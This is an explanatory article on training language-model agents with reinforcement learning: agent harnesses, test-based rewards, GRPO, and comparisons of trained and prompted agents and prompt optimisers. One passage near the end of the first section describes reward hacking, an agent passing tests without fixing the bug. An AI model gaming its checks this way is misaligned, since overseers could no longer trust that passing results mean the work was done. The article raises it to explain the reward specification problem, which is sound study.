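# Training language-model agents with reinforcement learning on real tasks, and the problem of specifying the reward

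## How a language-model agent works and how reinforcement learning trains it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A language-model agent uses such a network to do work that takes more than one step. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the work ends. Companies use these agents for programming, research and customer support.

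Developers can make an agent better at a job in two broad ways. They can rewrite the instructions and software around the model, by hand or by automated search, or they can train the model with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks many times, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm changes the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The method is decades old, and AlphaGo, the program that beat top human Go players in 2016, learned this way. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) points out that Go is easy to score because the program either wins or loses. Legal briefs have no such scoring rule, so someone has to write one before training can start.

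### The agent loop

For example, a user of a mathematics library might report that one of its functions returns a wrong answer. The agent receives the report and a copy of the repository, the folder containing the library's files, and must fix the function. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The software executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when a response contains a message and no tool call. The agent may say in that message that it has fixed the function, but the product of the run is the edited files.

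*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) shows one step of such a repair. The agent has opened a 3,093-line file that solves equations in whole numbers, and the viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time. The model writes a short thought (the code needs a check that all the powers are the same) and then a command to replace lines 404 to 407. The software makes the change and displays the new version. If the edit had contained a syntax error, a checker would have discarded it and prompted the model for another. A whole repair takes many such steps, in which the agent searches the code, opens a file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the failure and edits again.

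The harness is everything in this account except the network. According to Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, it includes the instructions, the tool definitions, the loop, the permissions and the management of the model's limited context. Context needs managing because the prompt grows with every step and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. Codex therefore replaces a long history with a shorter substitute when the token count passes a threshold.

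The same weights can perform quite differently in different harnesses. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, 300 repair tasks. It solved 11% of them with a plain Linux shell and 18% with purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together. Those scores are now far out of date. When *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced the benchmark of that name, with 2,294 repair tasks from 12 Python repositories, the best model solved 1.96%. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, models went from 40% to above 80% within a year, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

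### Scoring an attempt

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule that gives the probability of each next action, set here by the model's weights. The environment is the software the agent acts in, including the repository, the shell and the installed packages. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with every action, every tool result and the final output. The verifier gives the finished attempt a numerical score, which is called an outcome reward when it is given only once, at the end.

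For bug repair, the verifier is usually a program. In the training system of *LEGO-RL* (2026), each attempt runs in a fresh sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and the system checks the final state by running code there. Some tests fail before the repair and must pass after it, which shows that the bug is gone. Others pass before the repair and must still pass, which shows that it broke nothing they cover. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that under the SWE-bench rule, a partial fix counts as a failure, just as an empty submission does. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses the same all-or-nothing idea in training, with a reward of +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

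This kind of verifier checks the state of the world and ignores the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's last message reports a successful booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

With these pieces in place, the aim of training fits on one line:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they define, $\tau$ for a trajectory and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. $J$ is the average reward the agent would get over endlessly many attempts, and training adjusts the weights to raise it. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the older objective for language models, which scores a single response to a single prompt. In the agent version, the reward covers a whole sequence of actions and the environment's responses to them. *The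 Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general form that adds up a reward at every step. The outcome reward is the case where every term but the last is zero. Adding rewards at earlier steps to speed up learning is called reward shaping.

### The policy gradient

Nobody can compute $J$ directly, because there are far too many possible trajectories. The training algorithm samples some and estimates which small change to the weights would raise the average:

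$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \big(R(\tau)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Each $a_t$ is something the model wrote, and $s_t$ is the text in its context at that moment. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make $a_t$ more likely given $s_t$. Lambert explains the multiplier in front of it as scaling that change by how good the result was. The baseline $b$ is a typical score for the task, so training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above $b$ and less likely if it scored below.

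The formula never differentiates $R$, so the algorithm needs only the number that the verifier outputs. The verifier can therefore be any program, including a test suite. The environment's behaviour also drops out of the gradient, because the text a shell prints in response to a given command does not depend on the model's weights. Engineers therefore mask tool outputs from the training loss, so that the model learns to issue commands rather than to predict the shell's output.

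A drawback of using a single outcome reward is that the same multiplier applies to every action in the trajectory. If an agent wastes twenty steps in the wrong file and then finds the bug, the wasted steps become more likely along with the useful ones. Training separates the two only by averaging over many attempts, some without the detour. Working out which steps deserve credit is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as trajectories get longer.

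### Imitation, filtered imitation and reinforcement

A simpler way to train an agent is to collect demonstrations, such as records of skilled programmers fixing bugs, and adjust the weights to make those actions more likely. However, errors compound with this method. Understanding AI describes how Stephane Ross, a graduate student, trained a network around 2009 on recordings of himself playing a kart-racing game. Ross drove well, so the recordings rarely showed a kart near the edge of the track. When the network steered slightly off course, it ended up in situations that were rare in the recordings, made a worse mistake, and fell off the track. Ross fixed this by letting the network drive while he supplied the steering he would have used. This worked for the game, but no company could hire enough people to correct every kind of mistake a language model can make.

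Rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs no demonstrator. The model makes many attempts at each task, the verifier scores them, and ordinary imitation training uses the best ones and discards the rest. The model therefore learns from its own demonstrations, including any recoveries from its own errors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the procedure step by step.

Reinforcement learning proper also learns from failed attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes all three methods with one formula, which multiplies the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ by a coefficient that depends on the method. For demonstrations the coefficient is always 1. For rejection sampling it is 1 if the attempt passed and 0 if it failed. For reinforcement learning it can be negative, so a failed attempt can make the model less likely to repeat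 what it did.

DeepSeek's researchers compared these methods on a small model (1.3 billion weights) and two sets of maths problems. Drawing fresh attempts from the current model worked clearly better than drawing them once from the starting model, and the gap appeared late in training, when the current model had become very different from the starting one. Reinforcement learning beat both, but it took its scores from a learned reward model, while the other two methods checked answers by rule. The result is therefore evidence for the combination of changes and does not isolate the benefit of negative coefficients.

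### GRPO, with numbers

The formula still needs a baseline. The standard algorithm of the early 2020s, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same task and uses their own average. The multiplier for attempt $i$, its advantage, is

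$$A_i=\frac{R(\tau_i)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread around that average.

Say the agent makes eight attempts at the library bug and two pass all the tests. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433=+1.73$, and each failing one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433=-0.58$. Training then pushes up the probability of every token the model wrote in a passing attempt, with weight 1.73, and pushes down the probability of every token it wrote in a failing attempt, with weight 0.58. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 would give the same advantages, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

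| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no passes | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no failures |

In the top row, all eight attempts fail, so each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula actually gives zero divided by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The model therefore learns nothing from the task, even if one attempt nearly succeeded. It also learns nothing from a task that the agent always solves.

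In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how often a group of attempts contains both a pass and a failure. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability is $1-p^n-(1-p)^n$. For a task that the agent solves 5% of the time, that is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with thirty-two. Another concern is that a lone success carries seven times the weight of any single failure, as the second row of the table shows, so training amplifies the success even if it was a fluke.

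Full GRPO also limits how far the policy can move in two ways. Clipping limits the size of an update when the algorithm reuses a batch of attempts from a slightly older policy. The KL penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the model that training started from. Pu and colleagues tested the penalty on AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in simulated everyday apps. It made almost no difference for the first half of training. After about step 70, the run without it lost nearly all variety in its outputs and its score stalled at 81.6, compared with 87.3 with the penalty. They ran each variant only once, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

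Pu and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion weights to repair bugs, using groups of sixteen attempts and a harness with only a command line. They excluded training tasks from repositories that appear in the test set. After training, the model solved 47.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 31.3%. The harness and step budget were the same before and after, so the gain came from the change in weights.

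A model that seems to have learned to repair bugs may partly have learned to use a particular set of tools. Lambert cites an NVIDIA experiment that trained the same model by the same method on the same tasks in two different harnesses. Its score rose from 3.8% to 26.4% in the Codex harness, but only from 34.6% to 35.2% in Qwen Code, which it could already operate before the training.

### Why an agent task is harder than a maths problem

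GRPO was developed on maths problems, where the reward rule is very simple. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a version in which an answer receives a reward of 1 if it is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. The model sees the whole question and writes one response, and then the episode ends.

Repairing a bug takes far longer. Lambert estimates that an agent's trajectory runs from 100,000 to a million tokens, all under a single reward, and the number of tool calls may vary from two in one attempt to two hundred in another. The agent only ever sees part of the situation, either the hundred lines on display or the last command's output, and must take actions to find out more. Its actions also have side effects. A deleted file stays deleted for the rest of the attempt, so an early mistake changes the problem the agent faces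 later.

The actions are also slow because real software has to run. By Lambert's figures, one training run for an agent with 9 billion weights took two to three days on eight servers, and the sandboxes alone cost about $3,150. Sandboxes also crash, and a pass-or-fail reward scores a crash the same as a wrong answer. Pu and colleagues therefore remove attempts that crashed because of an infrastructure fault and keep those where the agent itself caused the crash.

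Methods developed for single-answer training do not always work for training agents. Wang and colleagues applied PPO and GRPO unchanged to models in simple puzzle worlds. Performance often improved early and then collapsed, and the models' varied reasoning shrank to a few stock phrases. The models were tiny by current standards, and Pu and colleagues' results suggest that larger groups and tighter constraints prevent much of this collapse.

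The remaining difference, which better algorithms cannot remove, is that a bug repair has no single correct answer. Many different patches can be correct, so comparing the agent's patch with the one the maintainers wrote would penalize good solutions that look different. Some training systems still use such a similarity score because it takes little compute. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends running the tests wherever they exist and keeping similarity as a supplement. But tests cover only the behaviour that their writers thought of, and every method described above treats the resulting reward as accurate. An attempt that passes the tests without repairing the bug, which is the simplest form of reward hacking, gets the same +1.73 as a real repair.

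The reward specification problem is how to turn what a person wants from a piece of work into a score that a computer can give to any attempt at it. The score must still measure what the person wants after thousands of updates have pushed the agent towards whatever raises it.

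## Agents that are prompted compared with agents that are trained

A developer adapts a prompted agent to a job only through its harness, and a trained agent by updating its weights on that kind of task. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang argue in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) that prompted agents "do not improve with more experience". Their weights stay the same however many times they attempt a task. In the paper's experiments, a small model trained with reinforcement learning often beat much larger models that were only prompted.

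The argument is that experience has no lasting effect unless it changes the weights, and that a small trained model can beat a large prompted one. Experiments from 2026 contradict the first claim, at least for large models, and give mixed support to the second.

### Learning without changing the weights

A harness can save a record of earlier attempts and add it to the prompt. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how much current models learn from such records in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with hidden rules that a model could not know from its training. In one game, the player wins a promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard doesn't help. An agent plays each game five or ten times with its weights fixed. Its learning gain is its average score over the last two or three plays minus its average over the same number of opening plays.

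The gain for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 depended on the harness. The model lost 5.1 points when the harness discarded everything between plays, and gained 11.4 when the prompt contained the full record of earlier plays. It gained 21.3 in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness that lets the model decide when to review old feedback or run a calculation, and 27.1 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. So a prompted agent can improve a good deal with experience, but only if it has memory.

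The size of the prompt limits this kind of learning. The harness that kept full records had to drop the oldest plays when the prompt ran out of room. Five or ten plays are very few by the standards of reinforcement learning. Pu and colleagues sampled 2,880 attempts at each of 90 training steps on AppWorld, or about 259,000 in all, more than any prompt could hold.

Small models seem to benefit much less from a record in the prompt. *Empowering GUI Agents via Autonomous Experience Exploration and Hindsight Experience Utilization* (2026) compares two uses of the same collected experience for agents that operate software through its graphical interface. A model with 7 billion weights scored 7.8% with no experience, 3.7% when the harness retrieved relevant experience into its prompt, and 19.9% after reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-weight model scored 0% with retrieval and 11.1% with training.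 The claim that experience must change the weights looks about right for models of this size. Yang and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-weight model.

### Twelve Kaggle competitions

MLE-bench is a benchmark of 75 agent tasks taken from machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. The agent receives a competition's data and must write code that trains a predictive model and submits predictions for a test set. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 12 of these tasks. In each attempt, the model wrote a short plan and one program, which ran in a sandbox. The reward was the grader's score for the predictions, adjusted to give partial credit to programs that crashed partway and extra weight to slow ones. Half of the prompts asked for a solution from scratch, and half asked for an improvement on an earlier one. This agent is much simpler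 than one that repairs bugs, because it makes no tool calls during an attempt.

They trained a separate copy of the model for each task, which took one to three days on eight GPUs. They compared these copies with published results for larger models running in AIDE, a harness that builds a tree of solutions and saves the best one. In those runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 24 hours per task and GPT-4o had 100 hours.

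| Task | Better score | Qwen 3B, prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | GPT-4o, prompted | Qwen 3B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult detection | higher | 0.870 | no valid entry | no valid entry | 0.895 |
| Essay scoring | higher | 0.331 | 0.794 | 0.759 | 0.746 |
| Requests for free pizza | higher | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| Tweet sentiment | higher | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.283 | 0.596 |
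| Tabular data, May 2022 | higher | 0.787 | 0.743 | 0.883 | 0.913 |
| Tabular data, December 2021 | higher | 0.827 | 0.645 | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Patent phrases | higher | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.588 | 0.527 |
| Plant disease photos | higher | 0.628 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Leaf species | lower | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.846 | 0.124 |
| Conductor materials | lower | 0.178 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.059 |
| Horror authors | lower | 0.596 | 0.701 | 0.546 | 0.404 |
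| Chatbot preferences | lower | 11.48 | 2.211 | 1.451 | 1.081 |

The trained model beat both Claude and GPT-4o on eight of the twelve tasks. Its results averaged 22% better than Claude's and 24% better than GPT-4o's across all twelve. A third large model, Llama 3.1 405B, outscored it on one of those eight, the May 2022 data. The trained model also beat the prompted version of itself on all twelve tasks.

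Running GPT-4o for 100 hours instead of 24 did not produce the kind of improvement that training did. The longer runs scored better on three tasks, the same on one and worse on seven, and neither run length produced a valid entry for insult detection. Many of these differences are probably noise between runs, since there is no obvious reason for a longer search to do worse.

The experiment's design favours the trained model. Yang and colleagues kept only tasks where the untrained model could write at least one valid program in 128 tries. This was reasonable, since reinforcement learning cannot start without some success, but it removed the tasks where a large model's initial advantage would matter most. Winning on eight of the twelve remaining tasks is therefore weak evidence about the other 63.

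The reward is a bigger problem, because it was the trained model's score on the test set, which is also the score the table reports. The model's entry in the table is the best of 128 final programs, picked by that score. The prompted agents had to choose a final solution without seeing their test scores. Kaggle competitors must do the same, as must anyone building a predictive model for real use, where the true answers arrive later, if at all.

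The averages also combine two advantages, finding better solutions and failing less often. On the December 2021 data, Claude's mean score over three runs is 0.645, with a standard error of 0.315. The score cannot exceed 1, so two runs must have scored above 0.9 and one close to zero. The trained model's 47% advantage on that task, one of the larger contributions to the 22% average, therefore comes from one failed Claude run.

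Some of the improvement also comes from the harness. When the researchers left out the prompts that asked for improvements on an earlier solution, the trained model's error on the leaf task was 0.469, slightly worse than Claude's. With those prompts, its error was 0.124, which gave it the largest relative lead over Claude in the table. On insult detection, none of the three large models produced a valid entry with AIDE, but GPT-4o scored 0.867 with a different harness, OpenHands.

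Yang and colleagues did not test any of the twelve models on a new task, and they list that as future work. They built something close to an optimiser for one competition at a time. That can be useful when the competition matters enough to justify days of GPU time, but their results are not evidence that the small model became a better machine-learning engineer.

Later projects trained one agent for many competitions. *AceGRPO* (2026) describes a training set of 134 competitions, which excludes 68 that overlap with MLE-bench, and a single two-day run on 16 GPUs. *MLExpert* (2026) compares training methods on MLE-Bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, with the harness held fixed. The untrained model reached medal standard in 37.9% of attempts. Imitation training on general agent tasks raised this to 47.0%, imitation training on machine-learning tasks to 62.1%, and a customised form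 of reinforcement learning to 72.7%.

Reinforcement learning did not always help. Starting from the model that scored 62.1%, training with GRPO lowered the score to 56.1%, and a PPO-style method lowered it to 60.6%. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of medals out of 66, which fits three runs over 22 competitions, so the PPO-style result is only one medal below the starting point. The customised method's lead of seven medals is more convincing, though still small.

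### LOOP on AppWorld

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports a comparison that better fits the usual idea of an agent. It uses AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated apps through 457 functions. A typical request is to like all of today's Venmo payments that involve the user's roommates. The agent has to log in, find out who the roommates are, search the feed and like the right payments. Unit tests then check that it made the requested changes and no others, and that any answer it gave is correct.

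The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on 72 tasks, three variants of each of 24 scenarios. The reward was the fraction of unit tests passed. Their algorithm, LOOP, samples six attempts at a task and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. It is close to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Restoring that division lowered performance by nine points. Their best run took 42 hours on 16 GPUs.

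Every agent in the comparison had the same short prompt with one worked example. Unlike the Kaggle models, the trained model was tested on tasks it had not trained on. It solved 71.3% of the normal test tasks, compared with 61.9% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, 48.8% for GPT-4o and 39.2% for the untrained model. On a harder set, which includes apps absent from the training tasks, the trained model solved 45.7% and o1 solved 36.7%.

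The 71.3% comes from the best of three training runs. The average over the three was 66.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.8, so the expected lead over o1 is 4.5 points rather than 9.4. The gain over the untrained model is large by either figure.

The training method mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues trained the model to imitate the benchmark's reference solutions, its score on the normal tasks fell to 6.2%. Those solutions rely on knowledge of the apps' contents, which an agent can only get by looking, and the model learned to reproduce memorised steps. Repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised the original model's score to 58.3%, a gain about 60% as large as the best LOOP run's.

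Chen and colleagues also counted how the model's behaviour changed on tasks outside the training set:

- It looked up a function's documentation 4.7 times per attempt, up from 3.0.
- It submitted several blocks of code at once, without waiting for the first result, about a sixth as often.
- It gave up after 8% of failed function calls, down from 23%.
- It used the word "dummy", usually a sign of an invented password or address, about a sixth as often.

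Before training, the model sometimes assumed that the user's roommates were the same people as the user's Venmo friends. After training, it looked the roommates up in the phone's contacts. The researchers report a thirtyfold drop in the use of "assume" and related words, but the drop was much smaller on the training tasks, from 1.94 to 1.54 uses per attempt.

A developer could write most of these habits into a prompt, such as reading the documentation first, never inventing a password, and retrying after an error. Every agent in the experiment had the same basic prompt, so the results compare training with minimal prompting and do not show how well the untrained model or o1 would have performed with such instructions.

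### Why OpenAI trained deep research end to end

AI companies have also chosen to train agents for commercial products. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. OpenAI built it by training a version of its o3 model with reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. OpenAI says the model learned from this training to plan a search over many steps, backtrack, and change course in response to what it found.

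The alternative was a fixed workflow, in which a programmer sets the sequence of steps and calls a language model at some of them. Josh Tobin, one of the product's leads, had built agents that way at a startup. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Tobin says that this gets a prototype working quickly but breaks down in real use, because nobody can anticipate every situation the agent will meet. The model also has to make decisions it wasn't trained to make. Training on the whole task deals with both problems, and Tobin sums up the reason as "you get what you optimize for". This reasoning supports training only if the developer can score the outcome they want.

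Tobin and his colleague Isa Fulford do think hand-written logic is sometimes useful. Fulford recommends a fixed workflow when the job is predictable, and Tobin would use ordinary code to enforce hard rules, such as never letting the agent touch a particular database. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) draws a similar contrast between systems that assign fixed roles to several agents and a single trained agent that chooses each next step itself.

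Tobin had tried both methods, but he and Fulford were also promoting a product. The published scores do not show which method is better, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same o3 model inside a well-built fixed workflow. Deep research got 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for o1, but it could also browse the web and run Python. On GAIA, a test of practical questions that require browsing and tools, it averaged 67.4% on single attempts, compared with 63.6% for the best earlier system.

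### Today's prompted agents are already trained

The models that lost to Yang's and Chen's small models date from 2024, when developers trained mostly for conversation and for problems with a single answer. Developers have since turned to training models for agent work. In 2025 OpenAI merged deep research with Operator, its agent for controlling a web browser, and the team discusses its reinforcement learning approach in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. By August 2026, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to work in a terminal and alongside other agents, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had openly aimed its training of Kimi K3 at agent benchmarks.

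Some of this training seems to be specific to the developer's own harness. In games that Li and colleagues designed, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 54.8 points in OpenAI's Codex harness and 41.1 in OpenCode. Opus 5 also did better in Claude Code. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to companies training models in their own harnesses and partly to companies fitting those harnesses to their models, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

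The training also covers some kinds of work much better than others. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had similar strong and weak fields. It suggests that this is partly because models get far more training on tasks close to programming than on specialised professional workflows.

Prompting a frontier model now means prompting a model already trained as an agent. When a small specialised model beats one, narrow training on a small model has beaten broad training on a large one. That result helps someone choosing a system, but it no longer tests whether training is better than prompting. A cleaner test keeps the same base model and harness and changes only the weights, as in MLExpert and in Pu and colleagues' work on bug repair. Training produced large gains in both.

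### Comparisons with newer models

AppWorld again offers the closest comparison. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion weights. It solved 32.4% of the normal tasks before training. After training, it averaged 83.2% over four runs and solved 86.9% in the run they submitted to the public leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model released in September 2025, solved 83.9% with a plain prompt, about the same as the trained model's average. With a more elaborate harness that selects written skills for each task, Sonnet 4.5 solved 89.3%, slightly more than the trained model's submitted run.

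Narrow training has a clearer advantage in some unusual environments. One is WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy an item that fits a description. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion weights, succeeded in only 17.2% of WebShop tasks, while trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights did far better.

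*OS-Wizard* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to operate scientific software by imitating collected trajectories. The model solved 46.6% of the tasks in the ScienceBoard benchmark, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models that helped collect the trajectories, solved 42.6%. But Qwen3.8-27B, an open model without this training, solved 42.0%, so frontier models may have little advantage on this benchmark to begin with.

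In *CacheRL*, Islam, Thakur and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent that scored 92% on a measure of correct tool use, compared with 94% for the larger GPT-5, while using about a hundredth of the computation. Most of the improvement came from imitation training on good examples. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but added little to the score.

*NKI-Agent* (2026) compared a large prompted model with a small trained one on writing low-level code for Amazon's AI chips, and the large model did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 solved none of the 60 tasks when it had to answer in one go, but 63.3% when it could use tools. The small model, with imitation training and the same tools, solved 25.0%. For the small model, training alone added 5.0 points and tools alone added 6.7, but the two together added 15.0, so training and harness work can reinforce each other. The small model also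 cost about a hundredth as much per token, which may matter more than the gap in accuracy if a developer can check the code cheaply and try again.

These results suggest only that specialised training can bring a small model up to the level of a much larger prompted one, and sometimes above it, when a job consists of many similar tasks that software can score. Even then, it does not do so reliably. The large models also keep changing, and none of these comparisons includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average scores of the models Li and colleagues tested in OpenCode.

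### General ability

A benchmark score after specialised training does not show whether a model has become better at acting in general. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of many kinds of decision-making task, partly separates general ability from skill at the tasks used in training. A model with 4 billion weights, trained to imitate a reference solver, had the best overall score, 0.447 on a scale whose maximum is the solver's own level. GPT-5 mini, with no training on the benchmark, scored 0.309. The trained model also led in navigation, planning, reasoning and memory, but GPT-5 mini had the highest generalisation score of all the agents, 0.437.

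Training on a wider range of tasks seems to improve a model on a wider range of tasks. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights that went through a long programme of reinforcement learning and was then tested on mathematics, programming, software engineering and agent tasks, among others. The model became more accurate and its answers got shorter. In OS-Wizard, where about a third of the training examples came from everyday applications, a 27-billion-weight model also improved on general desktop tasks, from 39.1% to 42.9%. Both projects included general material in the training, so neither shows that practice at one job carries over to others.

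Specialised training could also make a model worse at other tasks. Yang and colleagues tested each of their models only on the competition it had trained for, and Chen and colleagues tested theirs only on AppWorld, so neither experiment could have detected this.

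## Improving the prompt and the surrounding code instead of the model

Changing the harness leaves the model's weights alone, so it avoids the risk that specialised training will make the model worse at other tasks. A developer can restore the original agent by deleting the new instructions. This approach also works with models whose weights the developer cannot change, including most of the strongest ones.

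Many comparisons between prompted and trained agents, including the LOOP experiment, gave the prompted agent a harness that nobody had tuned for the task. A fairer comparison would use a harness that a program has improved by running the agent many times and learning from its failures. Several programs now do this, and on some tasks they match or beat training.

### Rewriting the prompt with GEPA

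In a single attempt, an agent may write pages of reasoning, call several tools and receive a detailed error message, but reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO reduce all of it to one number. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model can instead read the whole record and explain in words what went wrong. A few failures may then be enough to suggest a fix.

GEPA starts with a simple prompt and two sets of practice tasks, one for learning and one for comparing prompts. It then repeats four steps:

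1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the agent with it on three learning tasks.
2. Collect the record of each attempt, its score, and written feedback from the scoring program, such as a compiler error or a list of the criteria that the answer failed.
3. Give all of this to a language model, which rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the average score rises, add the prompt to the pool and score it on every comparison task.

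When GEPA has used all its allotted attempts, it returns the prompt with the best average score on the comparison tasks. If the agent makes several model calls with separate prompts, GEPA rewrites one prompt in each cycle.

In the first step, GEPA finds which prompts do best on each comparison task and picks one of them at random, favouring those that do best on more tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore be picked if it handles one unusual task better than any other prompt. A search that always picks the prompt with the best average tends to get stuck on variations of one idea. On four benchmarks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 points for always picking the prompt with the best average.

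One of the test systems answers questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The starting prompt for its second search was a single line asking for a query. GEPA's final version explains that the first search usually finds only one of the articles needed, so the second should look for what is missing and avoid rephrasing the question. In one of its examples, the first article covers a small parish but the question is about the population of the wider region, so the model should search for the region. A person would have had to read through many failures to write this prompt.

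Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping private data private) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
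| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average is 6 points higher than GRPO's, and its largest lead is 19 points, on HotpotQA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on every benchmark. The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. IFBench is a poor basis for this comparison because GRPO made the model slightly worse there and GEPA improved it by less than two points. Counting whole runs, GEPA still used 3 to 13 times fewer attempts than GRPO.

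### How strong the GRPO baseline was

GRPO barely improved the model on HotpotQA, which is suspicious because reinforcement learning usually works for question answering with search. The most likely explanation is too little training data. Agrawal and colleagues gave both methods the same practice tasks, 150 for HotpotQA and only 45 for AIME. The model made 24,000 attempts during GRPO training, or about 160 per HotpotQA question. A later study of question answering used almost 19,000 training questions. Pu and colleagues' AppWorld run used about ten times as many attempts as the GRPO run here.

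The main GRPO runs also used LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed by training only a small set of added weights. This probably matters less, because GEPA's lead was about the same when the researchers trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer. They also tried several GRPO settings by hand and used the validation score to decide when to stop training early. Their baseline is a reasonable attempt at training on a small budget, but it does not show what training can do on a large one.

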